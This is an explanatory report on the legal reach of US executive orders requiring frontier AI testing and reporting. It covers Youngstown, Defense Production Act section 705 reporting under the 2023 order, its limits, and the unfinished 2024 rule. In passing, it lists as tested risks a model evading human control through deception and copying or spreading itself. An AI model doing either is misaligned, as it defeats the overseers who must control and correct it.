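# Legal reach and durability of AI testing policy made by US executive order

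## What an executive order can and cannot require

No US federal statute requires developers of advanced artificial intelligence models to test them for dangerous capabilities before release. Since 2023, presidents have made policy on such testing mainly through executive orders, which are signed, published directives addressed mostly to federal agencies. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order called for companies to report their test results to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed an order that allows developers to volunteer certain models for government review before release. California, New York and the European Union have enacted binding duties, and members of Congress have introduced bills to create a federal one.

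Most of these measures concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The measures impose, or try to impose, either a testing duty, which requires a company to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities or other serious risks, or a reporting duty, which requires it to give the government information, such as the results of tests it has already run. The difference matters legally because a company under only a reporting duty may be able to comply by reporting that it ran no tests.

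### Where the president's power comes from

Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines an executive order, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Richards 2021), describes the practice as an accepted part of the office that goes back to George Washington. An order has legal force only if it rests on a power the president holds.

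In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Steelworkers had planned to strike a few hours later. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. Less than two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

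Justice Hugo Black, for the majority, held that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. The government conceded that no statute authorized it. Two existing laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman had not met them, and his lawyers called the procedure in one of the laws too cumbersome for the crisis. Black found no authority in the Constitution either, reasoning that a president whose job is to carry out the laws faithfully is not meant to make them. He added that Truman had acted as a legislature does, by giving reasons for a policy, proclaiming the policy as a rule of conduct and authorizing an official to write further rules under it.

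Courts today rely more on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three groups according to the will of Congress. When Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized an act, the president has all his own power plus all that Congress can delegate, and a challenger carries a heavy burden. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on his own independent powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Outcomes in this zone depend more on events than on legal theory. When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had already passed laws on taking over private property and Truman had used none of the methods they provided.

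Congress has neither required nor forbidden tests of AI models, so a bare presidential command to conduct them would seem to fall in the twilight zone, and a government lawyer would certainly start there. But silence from Congress helps a president only if he already has some power of his own, and the cases in which it did help are rather special. In one from 1915, Richards recounts, the Supreme Court let presidents set aside public land, which the government owned, after Congress had tolerated at least 252 such orders. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which the Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Review of Executive Orders* summarizes, the Court upheld orders suspending American claims against Iranian assets after the hostage crisis, largely because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle claims with foreign states. Neither case looks much like an order to a domestic company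 about a product it built with its own money.

National security is the better argument for a command without statutory backing, and it has some force where a model could help an attacker break into a power grid. Justice Jackson would have given the president the widest latitude to use armed force against the outside world, but not to turn that power inward on an economic dispute. Supporters of a testing order could answer that a dangerous model is nothing like a wage dispute. But Truman lost even though the country was at war and he was trying to protect the supply of steel, which went into nearly every weapon.

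A president needs no statute to instruct his own officials, which is why executive orders are usually drafted as instructions that a named secretary "shall" do something by a certain date. Such instructions give people outside the government little that they can enforce in court. The Federal Judicial Center describes lawsuits from the 1940s in which war workers claimed the extra pay that a 1942 order had promised for a seventh straight day of work. Federal courts dismissed the suits because the order did not rest on an act of Congress and so was not a federal law that the workers could enforce. Someone harmed by an untested AI model would face the same obstacle if the only rule on testing were a president's order.

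### One sentence in four legal forms

An executive order that cites no statute binds federal officials but not private developers. If a president signed such an order saying "every developer shall test its model before release", a company that ignored it would break no law. No agency could fine the company or otherwise enforce the order against it, because a president cannot create a penalty for private conduct on his own authority. The president can have an agency build a testing laboratory and invite companies to use it, and can dismiss an appointee who delays the work. Trump's June 2026 order cites no statute and disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that he had no lawful alternative without a statute, and predicts that courts would have stopped a compulsory scheme at once.

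Companies may cooperate even where an order cannot require them to. According to Just Security, a leading developer that cooperates gets a say in rules still under negotiation and a privileged position that smaller rivals will struggle to match. The government can also decline to buy untested models, but its purchasing power has legal limits. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an executive order against contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers, because it conflicted with federal labor law.

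An executive order can impose requirements on private firms if it has a statutory hook, an existing act of Congress that gives the president or an agency power over them. For example, if an act lets a department demand information from industry, the president can direct the department to send a demand to each developer, and each developer that receives one must answer. If a developer refuses, the department can enforce the demand in court through Justice Department lawyers. The penalty is the one Congress wrote into the act, and the president cannot raise it.

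A legal power to demand information allows an order to require every developer to report its tests, but it does not obviously allow an order to require every developer to run them. The 2023 order required reporting and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense. To require testing itself, the president would need a statute whose wording covers conducting tests.

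If some statute did give an agency power to set safety requirements for products like these, the agency could turn the sentence into a final rule, which is a completed, published and binding regulation. The rule would define "developer", "test" and "release", and would bind every company covered by those definitions without a separate letter to each. The agency would enforce it through its own orders or in court, again with penalties taken from the statute. But Kovacs explains in *Constraining the Statutory President* that an agency making a decision binding on the public must announce it in advance, take and consider comments, and explain the result, while a president exercising a power under a statute does not have to do any of this. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI controls would fare in American courts, worry that this process is too slow for the pace of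 AI development.

Last, Congress can enact the sentence as a statute, which binds every developer the text covers. Congress names the enforcer, sets the fine or prison term, and may allow injured people to sue, which a president acting on his inherent powers cannot do. A developer that still objects has to argue that the statute is unconstitutional, and the most likely argument is that a model, or its output, is speech. Mark and Scher consider the First Amendment status of software unsettled, but they expect courts to allow even a requirement for government approval before release, if it has proper procedural safeguards. A statute that required testing but left the release decision to the developer would be less restrictive, so it ought to be easier to defend.

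### How a challenge reaches a court

Voluntary measures are hard to challenge in court because federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the government caused and a ruling would repair. A developer that must pay for tests or be fined has such an injury, but one that merely dislikes a voluntary program probably does not, nor does an advocacy group that thinks the program is too weak. Columbia Law School's *Examining the Remarkable Rise of Ultra Vires Claims Against the Executive Branch* finds that courts often dismiss challenges to presidential action before reaching the substance, because the plaintiff lacks standing or the dispute is premature or already over.

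The plaintiff must then sue the right defendant. Suits against federal policy rely mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside final agency actions. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the state challenged the way the Secretary of Commerce had counted overseas military personnel in the census, which had cost it a seat in the House of Representatives. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Secretary's report was not "final agency action" because the president took the last step, and that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. Plaintiffs therefore usually sue the officials who carry out an order, as the steel companies did in 1952 when they sued Sawyer rather than Truman.

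Suing an agency can work when the agency has taken a final action, such as issuing a rule or a binding demand, but not when a statute leaves the last decision to the president personally. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) and rejected a challenge to the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, because officials had only made recommendations and the statute did not limit the president's discretion to accept them. If a law let the president personally decide which AI models needed testing, that decision could be much harder to challenge than the same decision made by the Secretary of Commerce.

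A plaintiff suing under the APA can argue that the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped a required procedure, or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, which in practice means without adequate reasons. Outside the APA, a plaintiff can still claim that an official acted *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), but the Supreme Court narrowed this claim in 2025. Under *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, it succeeds against an agency only if the agency acted entirely beyond its delegated powers and against a specific statutory prohibition, and it is usually unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court.

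*Unlawful but Unreviewable*, by Jacobi and Monast, describes three decisions from August and September 2025 in which panels of the appeals court in Washington went further. They read *Dalton* to bar constitutional claims whenever the real complaint is that the executive exceeded a statute. On this reading, *Youngstown* applies only when the president has no statute at all to rely on. The judges in the majority feared that plaintiffs would otherwise escape the limits on statutory claims by relabeling them as constitutional ones. Jacobi and Monast reply that the Court in *Dalton* said only that not every excess of statutory power violates the Constitution, which leaves open that some do. Petitions for the full court to reconsider were pending when they wrote in autumn 2025.

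Under the panels' reading, a president who ordered AI developers to run tests without citing any legal authority would face the full constitutional challenge, but one who cited a barely relevant statute might avoid it. The developer would then have to fit its case into the APA or the narrow *ultra vires* claim. The APA should usually be available, since a demand on a particular company will normally come from an agency. Developers would have the least recourse where the president acts directly.

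Winning a lawsuit against an executive order now tends to bring narrower relief than it once did. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court curbed nationwide injunctions, orders by which a single judge blocks a policy for everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* counted 34 cases with such injunctions in roughly the first five months of Trump's second term. Courts can still set a rule aside for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, or protect a nationwide class of plaintiffs. The curb on injunctions may not matter much for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and each can afford its own lawsuit.

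### Old statutes and new uses

Congress wrote most of the statutes a president might use to support a testing order long before large language models existed, so much depends on how broadly courts read them. For forty years, under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view that an old industrial law covers model evaluations carries weight only if its reasoning persuades them. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, in which case courts determine the limits of that discretion.

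Under the major questions doctrine, a court also expects clear authorization from Congress before it accepts that an executive official holds a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 against a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans and against a plan to shift power generation away from coal, and in 2023 against the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. In each case the words of the statute could be stretched to cover the action, but the Court did not believe that Congress had meant them to authorize anything so large.

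The most important recent test concerned tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, among other economic measures. Trump used the act in 2025 to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the government's case relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by sixteen others.

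The six justices in the majority agreed on how to read the text. None of the nine verbs listed in the act is about raising revenue. The government could find no other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax, and no earlier president had found a tariff power in this one. The six split on the major questions doctrine. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion in which he relied on the doctrine and refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court in three camps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026), an early comment, counts four separate opinions that embrace the doctrine,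 each in its own way. The doctrine evidently survives, but the case does not settle its exact content.

Developers and the government would disagree about how far the tariff ruling applies to an AI testing order. A developer would argue that it applies fully, because the industry is enormous, no president before 2023 had used an old statute to supervise the release of software models, and Congress knows how to create a licensing system when it wants one. Before the ruling, Mark and Scher concluded that requiring government approval for AI models would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. The government would answer that the tariff case was decided on the taxing power, which the Constitution gives to Congress and which both sides agreed the president lacks in peacetime. It would add that telling a company to run a test is regulation in the ordinary sense, and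 that the cost is tiny compared with tariffs the government expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion. Roberts also left room for Congress to give presidents flexibility in national security matters, and the Court declined to say how far the power to regulate imports extends.

A developer would have a stronger case than the government against a general licensing system, but not against a narrow demand for information under a statute that mentions information. The case for a compulsory test is less clear and would depend on the wording of the statute the order relied on. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be a poor basis for a general rule because the threat must come mainly from abroad and the president's powers extend to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The act may not cover an American company that releases its own model to American customers.

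A policy can sometimes survive the loss of its statutory basis. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the administration imposed replacement tariffs within hours under another law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 mentions duties but caps them at 15 percent and 150 days. A president who can use a second statute can often continue the policy, but only on the terms Congress set in that statute.

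### How each form ends

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone revokes it. Any later president can revoke it with a signature, without giving reasons. Richards follows one example through four administrations. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice that employees need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated, or make an order last by ratifying it. The Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified Warren Harding's 1923 order creating an oil reserve in Alaska when it later passed the Alaska statehood law.

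An agreement between an agency and a company ends according to its terms, and a voluntary testing agreement normally lets either side leave when it wants. But the terms of some agreements may restrict an agency's withdrawal. In 2025 the Department of Transportation tried to withdraw from an agreement with New York over congestion charges for drivers. Columbia Law School reports that a judge temporarily blocked the withdrawal because federal regulations allowed the department to terminate only on grounds stated in the agreement, and the agreement stated none.

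A final rule is harder to remove. An agency that wants to repeal one must normally go through notice and comment again and justify the repeal. The Supreme Court established the second requirement in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after the Reagan administration dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The Court found the repeal arbitrary because the agency, having decided that automatic belts would do little good, scrapped the whole requirement without considering a rule for airbags alone. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the Court held that a change of policy faces no higher standard than a new policy. The agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better. It owes a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings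 of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old rule. A new administration can meet these requirements, but doing so usually takes a year or more. A proposed rule has no such protection because it never bound anyone, and the agency can simply leave it unfinished.

A statute lasts until the legislature repeals it, a court holds it invalid or it expires under its own terms. Repealing a federal statute takes a vote of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. The president cannot cancel a statute, or even part of one, alone. Congress tried to give him that power over certain spending and tax provisions, but the Supreme Court struck down the grant in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). He can, however, appoint officials who enforce a statute weakly, and developers might then pay little attention to a testing law for years while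 it remained law.

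## The 2023 reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. In section 4.2 he relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from private companies. Congress passed the act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

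### What companies had to report

The main duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. Biden defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), work across many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

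A company in this group had to tell the government about any current or planned training of such models, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who owned and held each model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) and what physical and digital security protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behavior, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives.

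Biden required companies to report the results of tests based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, had yet to write. Until that guidance existed, they had to include the results of any tests they had conducted on whether a model could make biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. NIST published drafts of its guidance for these models but no final version before the order ended, so these interim requirements remained relevant until then.

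Any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The duty to report on models applied only to companies, so a university that trained a large model on its own machines would have had to report the cluster but arguably not the model. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) and to clusters in a single data center able to perform 10^20 operations per second.

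The order's only deadline for these duties applied to the secretary, whose department had 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the requirements. Companies then had to report "on an ongoing basis", at intervals the department chose. The order did not link reports to the release of a model.

### Results of tests, but no duty to test

Section 4.2 did not clearly require anyone to run a test. Until NIST finished its guidance, companies had to report only the results of tests they had conducted. After that, they had to report the results of any developed model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing", which is more ambiguous. Read strictly, this wording could imply that every finished model would have undergone such tests, so a company with nothing to report would be in breach. But a court would probably have wanted clearer wording before finding a duty to build and pay for a testing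 program, particularly in a provision based on a power to collect information.

Section 4.2 also gave the government no power to block a model's release, delay it or attach conditions to it. A company could have complied by reporting a terrible test result and releasing the model anyway. Officials who read such a report could have called the company, warned other agencies or looked for another law to use. The fact sheet that the White House issued with the order gave a stronger impression, presenting the measures as a way to ensure that AI systems were safe before companies made them public.

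### How the authority reached the Commerce Department

The authority for the demand comes from section 705 of the DPA. It lets the president obtain information from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", if the information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the act (quoted in Levin 2025, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee). The president may also require reports and the keeping of records, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The power expressly includes gathering information for studies of how well US industry can support the national defense.

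Congress requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that officials, before using the power, define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data. The Commerce Department has had standing regulations for its industry surveys since 2015.

President Obama assigned most DPA powers to cabinet members in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and the Secretary of Commerce holds the power in section 705. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, uses it to survey industry. In 2023, Biden directed the secretary to apply this existing power to a new subject, so he did not need to delegate it.

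Shortly before the 90 days ran out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department was using the DPA for a survey that would require companies to report each time they trained a new large language model and share the safety results. On January 29, 2024, the White House announced that the department had used the act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. The department published neither a list of recipients nor their answers. In September 2024, it called the survey a pilot when it proposed a permanent reporting rule, which it never completed.

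A developer that received no demand had no legal duty to report, even if its model was well above the threshold.

A person who willfully fails to comply with a demand under section 705 faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If someone refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can also ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) confirms that the maximum fine was still $10,000 in August 2026. That amount is negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but the prison term is a more serious matter for the executive who decides to withhold a report.

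The confidentiality rules favor the company. Officials may not disclose information that the president deems confidential, or that the company has asked to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The act also contains a liability shield. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone, quotes the provision, under which nobody owes damages or penalties for acts that result from complying with an order under the act. A developer could therefore hand over documents that a contract required it to keep secret. But outside researchers had no way to check what any developer had reported.

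Biden did not use all the authority in section 705. The section allows officials to inspect a company's property, so a president could argue that they may examine a model themselves, perhaps by running their own tests on it. The Biden administration never made this argument, and a court might well reject it on the grounds that Congress had factories and account books in mind.

### One training run in 2024

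Suppose that in February 2024 a developer plans to train a model large enough to fall under the reporting duty, using chips it rents in a data center. The duty applies before training starts because the developer already intends to build the model. When the Commerce Department requests a report, the developer describes its plans and how it will protect the training process from intruders. The data center's owner possesses the computing cluster, so if the cluster is large enough, the owner reports its location and computing power. The order did not say whether renting counts as acquiring, so it is unclear whether the developer must report the cluster too.

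Training runs from May to August. The developer now has weights, so it reports that it owns them and that a cloud company stores a copy. It also reports how each company protects its copy. In September its staff test whether the model can help with biological weapons. They find that without safeguards it gives a novice useful advice on one difficult step, and they train it to refuse most such requests. They also test how well it finds flaws in software. They do not test whether it can copy itself to other computers, because the engineer who would have built that test has left.

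In its next report, the developer must include the biological and cyber results and describe the training it added. It has not tested for self-copying, and the department cannot use section 4.2 to order that test. The biological result may alarm officials and lead them to ask for a meeting, but the developer can attend and still release the model in October without changing anything.

If the developer left the biological result out of its report, it would be breaking the law. To convict anyone, though, prosecutors would have to prove that the omission was willful, and they might never learn of the test unless an employee told them. Section 705 would let the government demand the company's records and question its staff under oath, but someone would first have to suspect that a result was missing. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order, ending the instruction behind the reports.

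### Did the Defense Production Act cover it?

Supporters of the reporting duty could point first to how broadly Congress wrote section 705. It covers any person and nearly any method of collecting information, and it lets the president judge what is appropriate. The act also defines national defense broadly. As the Congressional Research Service quotes it, the definition includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Congress added critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. A model that can find unknown flaws in power grid software bears on both, as does the theft of such a model's weights by a hostile state.

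It also helped that the Commerce Department has used section 705 for decades to survey industries. Levin says these assessments are meant to monitor trends, compare companies' performance and draw attention to shrinking manufacturing capability. Some surveys have dealt with security more than production. In 2011, the department required telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to disclose foreign-made equipment in their networks or risk criminal penalties, because officials feared Chinese espionage. This precedent is quite close to the AI reports, since officials were investigating a possible danger in a commercial technology rather than a shortage.

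The general law on government demands for information also favors the government. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may require reports from a company if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A supporter of the reporting duty would add that the armed forces use commercial AI and depend on a few suppliers for it, so if those suppliers' models are unreliable or easy to steal, the country has the kind of supply problem the DPA is meant to detect. Biden's order makes this connection at the start of section 4.2, which gives its purpose as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

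Critics, among them Republican lawmakers and free-market groups, replied that the DPA concerns production for defense. It lets the government put its own orders first, allocate scarce materials and pay for new factories. Section 705 lets the government collect information only to enforce or administer the act. A critic would therefore object that a test for biological weapons knowledge does not help the government with any of these tasks. On this view, section 4.2 turned a law about having enough of something into a law about whether companies should be making it, mainly by including the word "safe".

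Even the act's more surprising uses support this argument. Levin recounts that federal agencies used it to prioritize housing and electrical repairs after the 2017 hurricanes, to buy 30,000 ventilators from General Motors in 2020, and to relieve the infant formula shortage of 2022. None of these looks much like national defense, but in each case the government was trying to get something made or delivered, whereas the AI reports were about a product that companies were already racing to make. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains more broadly that the act has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". He is objecting to subsidies for favored industries, but critics of the AI order also worried that the definition had no clear limit.

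Critics could also object to the words "on an ongoing basis". A survey describes an industry at one point in time, but section 4.2 would require a developer to report its plans, security and test results for as long as it stayed in business, which is closer to bank supervision. Congress usually creates such a system explicitly, through a separate statute with its own limits. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which did address AI risk, directed NIST to develop a framework for voluntary use. Critics could read this as a choice against compulsion, or at least as evidence that nobody in Congress thought a 1950 law already gave the government a compulsory power.

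The critics' best point is that the government may demand information only for the DPA's purposes, even though it may demand it from "any person." This argument would have been stronger against some parts of the duty than others. The reports on computing clusters resemble an ordinary industrial survey and would probably have survived a challenge easily. Reports on the security of model weights clearly relate to homeland security, and the cyber test results clearly relate to critical infrastructure. A demand for tests of how a model might influence "real or virtual events" is much harder to connect to any of the DPA's purposes.

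Section 705 expressly allows the president to require reports and record-keeping, which weakens the objection to continuing reports. The 2020 law does not settle the matter, because inviting people to follow voluntary standards does not forbid the government from demanding information under another statute.

Two Supreme Court decisions since 2023 might have changed the government's odds somewhat. After *Loper Bright* (2024), a judge would decide independently what "administration" of the act means, though the words "in his discretion" are the kind of express grant that courts still respect. The tariff ruling of February 2026 would encourage a challenger to invoke the major questions doctrine. But a confidential reporting duty, which burdens a developer little and leaves it free to do as it likes with the model, is far less sweeping than a tariff on nearly every import. The government would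 probably have won on most of the duty, but its case would have been weakest on the test results, the part that mattered most to AI safety.

Congress never had to vote on extending the DPA while the Commerce Department was using it to collect reports on AI models, so renewal of the act cannot be taken as approval of the reporting duty. Congress has renewed provisions of the act at least 53 times since 1950, but the last renewal before the AI order was in 2018. The next was in November 2025, ten months after Trump revoked the order.

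### Why no test case came

No developer is known to have challenged the reporting duty in court, and no judge ruled on it before the order ended. Only the few companies that received demands had standing to sue, and they had little reason to. Seven leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release and share information about risks with governments. They were running many of the tests anyway. Writing up the results for a confidential survey was a small burden compared with the publicity of suing to keep dangerous test results from the government. A developer that sued would also have annoyed the department that controls its chip exports.

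Think tanks and other groups that opposed the order on principle received no demands, so they generally lacked standing. People who thought the duty too weak had no case either, because Biden included the usual clause that the order created no enforceable rights. Even a developer willing to sue might have waited, since few models released in 2024 were large enough to be covered, the permanent rule was only a proposal, and Republicans promised in their platform that summer to repeal the order. A lawsuit begun in early 2024 could easily have outlasted the duty.

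If a company had refused to answer, the Justice Department could also have started a court case, either to enforce a subpoena or to prosecute. No company is publicly known to have refused.

### A power that expires

Most of the DPA expires under section 717 unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service lists four provisions that do not expire: section 104, which bars wage and price controls that Congress has not authorized; section 707, the liability shield; section 708, on voluntary agreements between companies and the government; and section 721, on the review of foreign investments. Section 705, which contains the power to compel information, is not on the list and is therefore temporary. The permanent provisions let companies cooperate voluntarily on national defense with some protection from antitrust law.

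Congress let the Act's temporary parts lapse on September 30, 2025, and revived them in November with an extension to January 30, 2026. Congress had retroactively covered an earlier, longer gap, from October 1990 to August 1991. The 2025 lapse did not affect AI policy because Trump had already revoked the order. If the order had still been in force, the department would have gone about six weeks without its clearest basis for new demands.

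It is less clear whether demands made before the lapse would have remained in force. Haynes Boone explains that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse, but that the expiry clause protects any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into" beforehand. A company does not enter into an obligation to answer a government survey, so this protection probably does not extend to reporting duties. However, section 705 grants the power to demand information while the act is in effect and for two years afterwards, so the government could argue that such demands remain lawful after an expiry. A company would answer that Congress ended section 705 along with the rest of the act when it let the expiry clause take effect, and that the government needs no information to administer an act that is no longer in force. No court appears to have settled the question.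 A separate federal statute preserves penalties for offenses committed before a temporary law expires, so a company that had defied a demand before the lapse could still face penalties.

In December 2025 Congress used the annual defense authorization act to extend the DPA to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated August 2, would extend it again, to December 11, 2026. The text of the spending bill before the House, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), still had a division of that name. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 on August 8 and the House by 370 to 48 on September 1. Trump signed it on September 2.

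The administration was still using the act that October, when officials announced $42 million for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Defense Department and other agencies also depend on the act for routine purchasing. Haynes Boone cites a count of more than 2.5 million priority contracts and orders from fiscal years 2018 to 2024. Congress therefore has strong reasons unrelated to AI to keep renewing the act, and renewal also keeps section 705 in force. But an AI reporting duty based on section 705 would depend on renewals that have lately lasted only a few months each. As of December 5, 2026, the act was due to expire on December 11.

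### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would replace these short extensions with one lasting until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August.

The bill would change section 705 directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would raise the maximum fines for refusing to provide information and for breaching confidentiality from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also forbid the president to use section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information. The Commerce Department could still ask for test results, but a developer would have to remove users' personal details from any conversations it included.

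A less conspicuous change could matter more. In June 2026 Representative Warren Davidson, who chairs the subcommittee responsible for the act, proposed adding a text with the same title to the annual defense bill. Davidson (2026), *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705. The president could then demand only information "necessary" to enforce or administer the act, and a court would have much less reason to defer to his judgment of what was necessary. Information for studies of industry would have to be "essential" to the study. Under this wording, a developer fighting a demand like Biden's would have a much better case, but would face a larger fine if it lost.

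Davidson's text would also require every civil challenge to an action under the DPA to be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, where panels narrowed constitutional claims against the executive in 2025. A developer could no longer start in a more favorable district court elsewhere.

Other parts of the bill would affect AI less directly. H.R. 7688 would add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense, which might help a future president justify questions about models and biological weapons. It would let the government put its orders ahead of others only during declared emergencies and disasters. That limit became of some interest to AI companies after the Pentagon threatened in 2026 to invoke the DPA against the developer Anthropic. The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, composed of officials from agencies that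 use the act, to study, among other things, how AI affects activities essential to the national defense. The subcommittee would analyze and report, but the bill's description of its work includes no power to test models or make companies test them.

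## The unfinished rules of 2024 and the revocation of January 2025

In January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a survey only to companies that officials had identified as building, or planning to build, very large models. Eight months later, it proposed a regulation that would have required companies to come forward on their own and report regularly. The regulation was still unfinished when Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025.

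### Reports every quarter

The department published the proposal on September 11, 2024, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have applied to any US citizen or permanent resident, any organization formed under US law and anyone located in the country who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, came to possess a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. It would also have counted academic institutions and research centers as companies, closing a gap that arguably let universities avoid reporting on their models. The proposal dropped Biden's condition that a cluster be in a single data center, so splitting chips between two nearby buildings would not necessarily have avoided a report.

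Anyone covered would have had to email the bureau on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October with a notice of such activities planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and seven days to clarify them. A company that stopped doing this work would have had to confirm by email for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

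The questions had to cover training plans, the security of model weights and the results of red-team tests, as in Biden's order. The department added any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. Officials could have used this addition to ask a company why it had skipped a test, but they still could not have made it run one. In explaining the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted", which supports the narrow reading of Biden's ambiguous wording. The proposed text also left out his reference to guidance from NIST, so each company could apparently have reported on tests of its own design.

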